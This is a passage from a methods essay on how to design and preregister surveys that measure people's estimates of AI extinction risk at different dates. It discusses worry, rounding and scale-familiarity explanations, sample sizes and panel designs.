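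After revision, the worried person's answers look much more like those of someone who believes in a steady risk. They rise sensibly with the date, from 5% to 10%, but the person raised the second figure only because the form showed that 5%, 6% and a remaining risk of 5% are inconsistent. Anyone analysing only the final answers would conclude that the respondent had a considered view of the late century.

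The noisy respondent differs from the others in answering the repeated question with 12% and 4%. But one repeat can't reliably identify such people. If each answer varies around a stable view with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, two answers from the same person will be at least as close as 5% and 6.6% about one time in six. Noise matters less for group comparisons because it averages out. Noise of this size, added to an existing standard deviation of 2, would raise the number needed in each group from 251 to about 314.

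### Does a flat first answer mean that people are reporting worry?

If the first answers pass the equivalence test but the same people give clearly higher probabilities for later dates in step 4, that is the result the worry account predicts. On that account, people asked a single question consult a feeling that isn't tied to any date. When they see several dates, they notice the difference and adjust their answers.

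*Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004), a study of how people value things, offers some support. When people value things by feeling, they respond to whether something is present but hardly to how much of it there is, whereas when they calculate, they respond more evenly to each increase. If people judge probabilities by feeling too, mentioning extinction would prompt a number, and adding fifty years to the time horizon would raise it only a little.

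But other explanations predict the same result. *When is more better?* (2005) lists three causes of insensitivity to magnitude: reliance on feeling, difficulty in judging an amount by itself, and seeing each amount separately. Everyone who answers the first question sees only one date, and most people have no idea what a normal chance of catastrophe over 24 or 74 years would be. They might think calmly and still choose 5% because it seems reasonable for something unlikely. Rounding could also produce the pattern. A person who believes the chance is 4% by 2050 and 6% by 2100 might answer 5% to either question, but give more exact numbers in step 4 to show that the two differ.

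The worry ratings can't settle this. A strong correlation between worry and estimated risk would fit the worry account, but it could also arise because anyone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone has good reason to be worried.

The evidence that feelings flatten judgements is also less secure than the original experiments suggested. FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2004 research, with mixed results. In one experiment on valuing music books and cash, the effect was in the predicted direction but small. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* records a failed replication of related research on feelings and risk, with a very small effect in the opposite direction. There is better evidence that feelings influence the level of perceived risk. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two large replications in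 which people who judged a technology riskier also judged it less beneficial. But a feeling could raise someone's estimates for every date without making them equal.

Random changes to the first question would help to distinguish the explanations. The table gives what each one predicts about the difference between answers for 2050 and 2100:

| Change to the first question | If people report worry | If the scale is unfamiliar | If people round |
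|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about worry beforehand | Difference grows | Little change | Little change |
| Show familiar risks and their probabilities over the same period | Little change | Difference grows | Little change |
| Ask for an answer to one decimal place | Little change | Little change | Difference grows |

Step 1 already makes the first of these changes. Political scientists have used the same method to study people whose survey answers express support for their party. *What Ordinary Survey Data Can*, a set of slides on such research, calls it letting people "blow off steam". Researchers asked whether someone had good values before asking how attractive that person was, or told people they would get to answer the values question later. In preliminary results, the partisan gap in attractiveness ratings fell by 48%. The usual effect of such methods is probably smaller. PoliSciData's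 *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarises Matthew Graham's review of two decades of studies on the subject.

Removing the expressive part of people's answers doesn't necessarily make them think harder about the question. *Less Partisan but No More Competent* reports four survey experiments, with 10,614 respondents in the United States and Israel, on whether people could tell facts from opinions. Letting respondents first say whether they agreed with a statement made their answers less partisan but no more accurate. In the AI study, rating worry first might similarly lower the estimates for both dates without increasing the difference between them. Only a larger difference would support the claim that worry had been obscuring people's views about time. Rating worry might also remind people of it and strengthen its influence, so finding no larger difference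 would not rule out that claim.

The most useful addition would be the list of familiar risks, shown to a random half of the people in each worry condition. This would test the two main rivals in the same survey. The list has to cover the same period as the question, so people asked about 2050 would see the risk of a flood, a house fire or a major earthquake over 24 years. It also has to include both common and rare events, since very rare examples can lower estimates sharply.

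Researchers need far more people to test whether a change to the survey alters the response to the date than to test the response itself. To detect a difference of 0.5 in the shift between 2050 and 2100, they would need about 2,009 people in total for those two extinction questions alone, four times the 502 needed to detect a shift of 0.5. By combining the three levels of harm, the nine-question study could detect a difference of about 0.55 with 822 people for each date, half of whom rate their worry first, provided that the difference is similar at every level.

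Thinking about a small risk can also make it seem larger. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, the Forecasting Research Institute's plans for work after the persuasion tournament, warns that people often treat tiny probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. Estimates might therefore rise during the survey regardless of which date the next question asks about. Because step 4 presents the questions in random order, researchers can estimate this rise separately from the effect of the date.

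### What if only 100 experts will take part?

Nine groups would leave about 11 experts in each, too few to learn much from their first answers. It would be better to ask 50 experts first about extinction by 2050 and another 50 first about extinction by 2100. This design would have an 84% chance of detecting the full benchmark shift of 1.18, but would usually miss a shift of 0.5. The researchers could then say whether experts' first answers rise as fast as a constant hazard would require, but a nonsignificant result would not show that experts ignore the date.

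All 100 people could still answer every question afterwards. If their answers for the two dates have a correlation of 0.8, comparing each person's answers could detect a shift of about 0.35. This comparison can't replace the first answers, though. Greenwald argues that researchers who want to know how people respond without practice have to use separate groups.

A study could also use a standing panel. Half the experts could estimate the risk of extinction by 2050 in one wave and by 2100 several months later, while the other half do the reverse. The first wave provides a clean comparison between groups, and the two waves together provide a within-person comparison in which people are less likely to remember their earlier answers. If answers correlate at 0.6 across waves, this design could detect a shift of 0.5 with about 100 experts.

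Opinions may change between waves. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people identical questions before and after an event at Harvard University, so a change in their answers could reflect what they had heard there. News could have the same effect on a panel. Giving the two halves of the panel the questions in opposite orders removes the effect of any change in opinion that is equal for everyone, but not of one that affects estimates of the risk by 2050 more than estimates of the risk by 2100.

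### What should the researchers register in advance?

Before collecting data, the researchers should publish a dated analysis plan. The nine first questions allow 18 comparisons in which only the date or only the severity differs. Even if neither affected anyone's answers, about one of the 18 comparisons would probably be significant at the 5% level, and a researcher without a plan could present it as the main finding.

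| Decision | Rule for this study |
|---|---|
| Main comparison | First answers for extinction by 2050 and by 2100 |
| Equivalence margin | 0.5 in log-odds, in either direction |
| Answers of 0% and 100% | Replace with 0.01% and 99.99%, then repeat the analysis with 0.1% and 99.9%, and with 0.001% and 99.999% |
| Flat and reversed answers | Keep all of them and count them separately, along with pairs in which both answers are 0% |
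| Impossible answers | Remove only numbers below 0% or above 100% |
| People who leave early | Keep their first answers, and report how many left after seeing each date |
| Noise | Compare the share of reversals with the share of equally large falls on the repeated question |
| Sample size | Set it from the pilot, and stop recruiting at that number whatever the results |
| Evidence for the worry account | First answers respond more to the date when people rate their worry beforehand |
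| Evidence for an unfamiliar scale | First answers respond more to the date when people see the list of familiar risks |

The plan should also give the smallest change that would count as evidence in the last two rows. For the worry question, the smallest change the full sample can reliably detect is about 0.55. If the interval for the change includes both zero and 0.55, the researchers should report that the study couldn't tell whether people were expressing worry.
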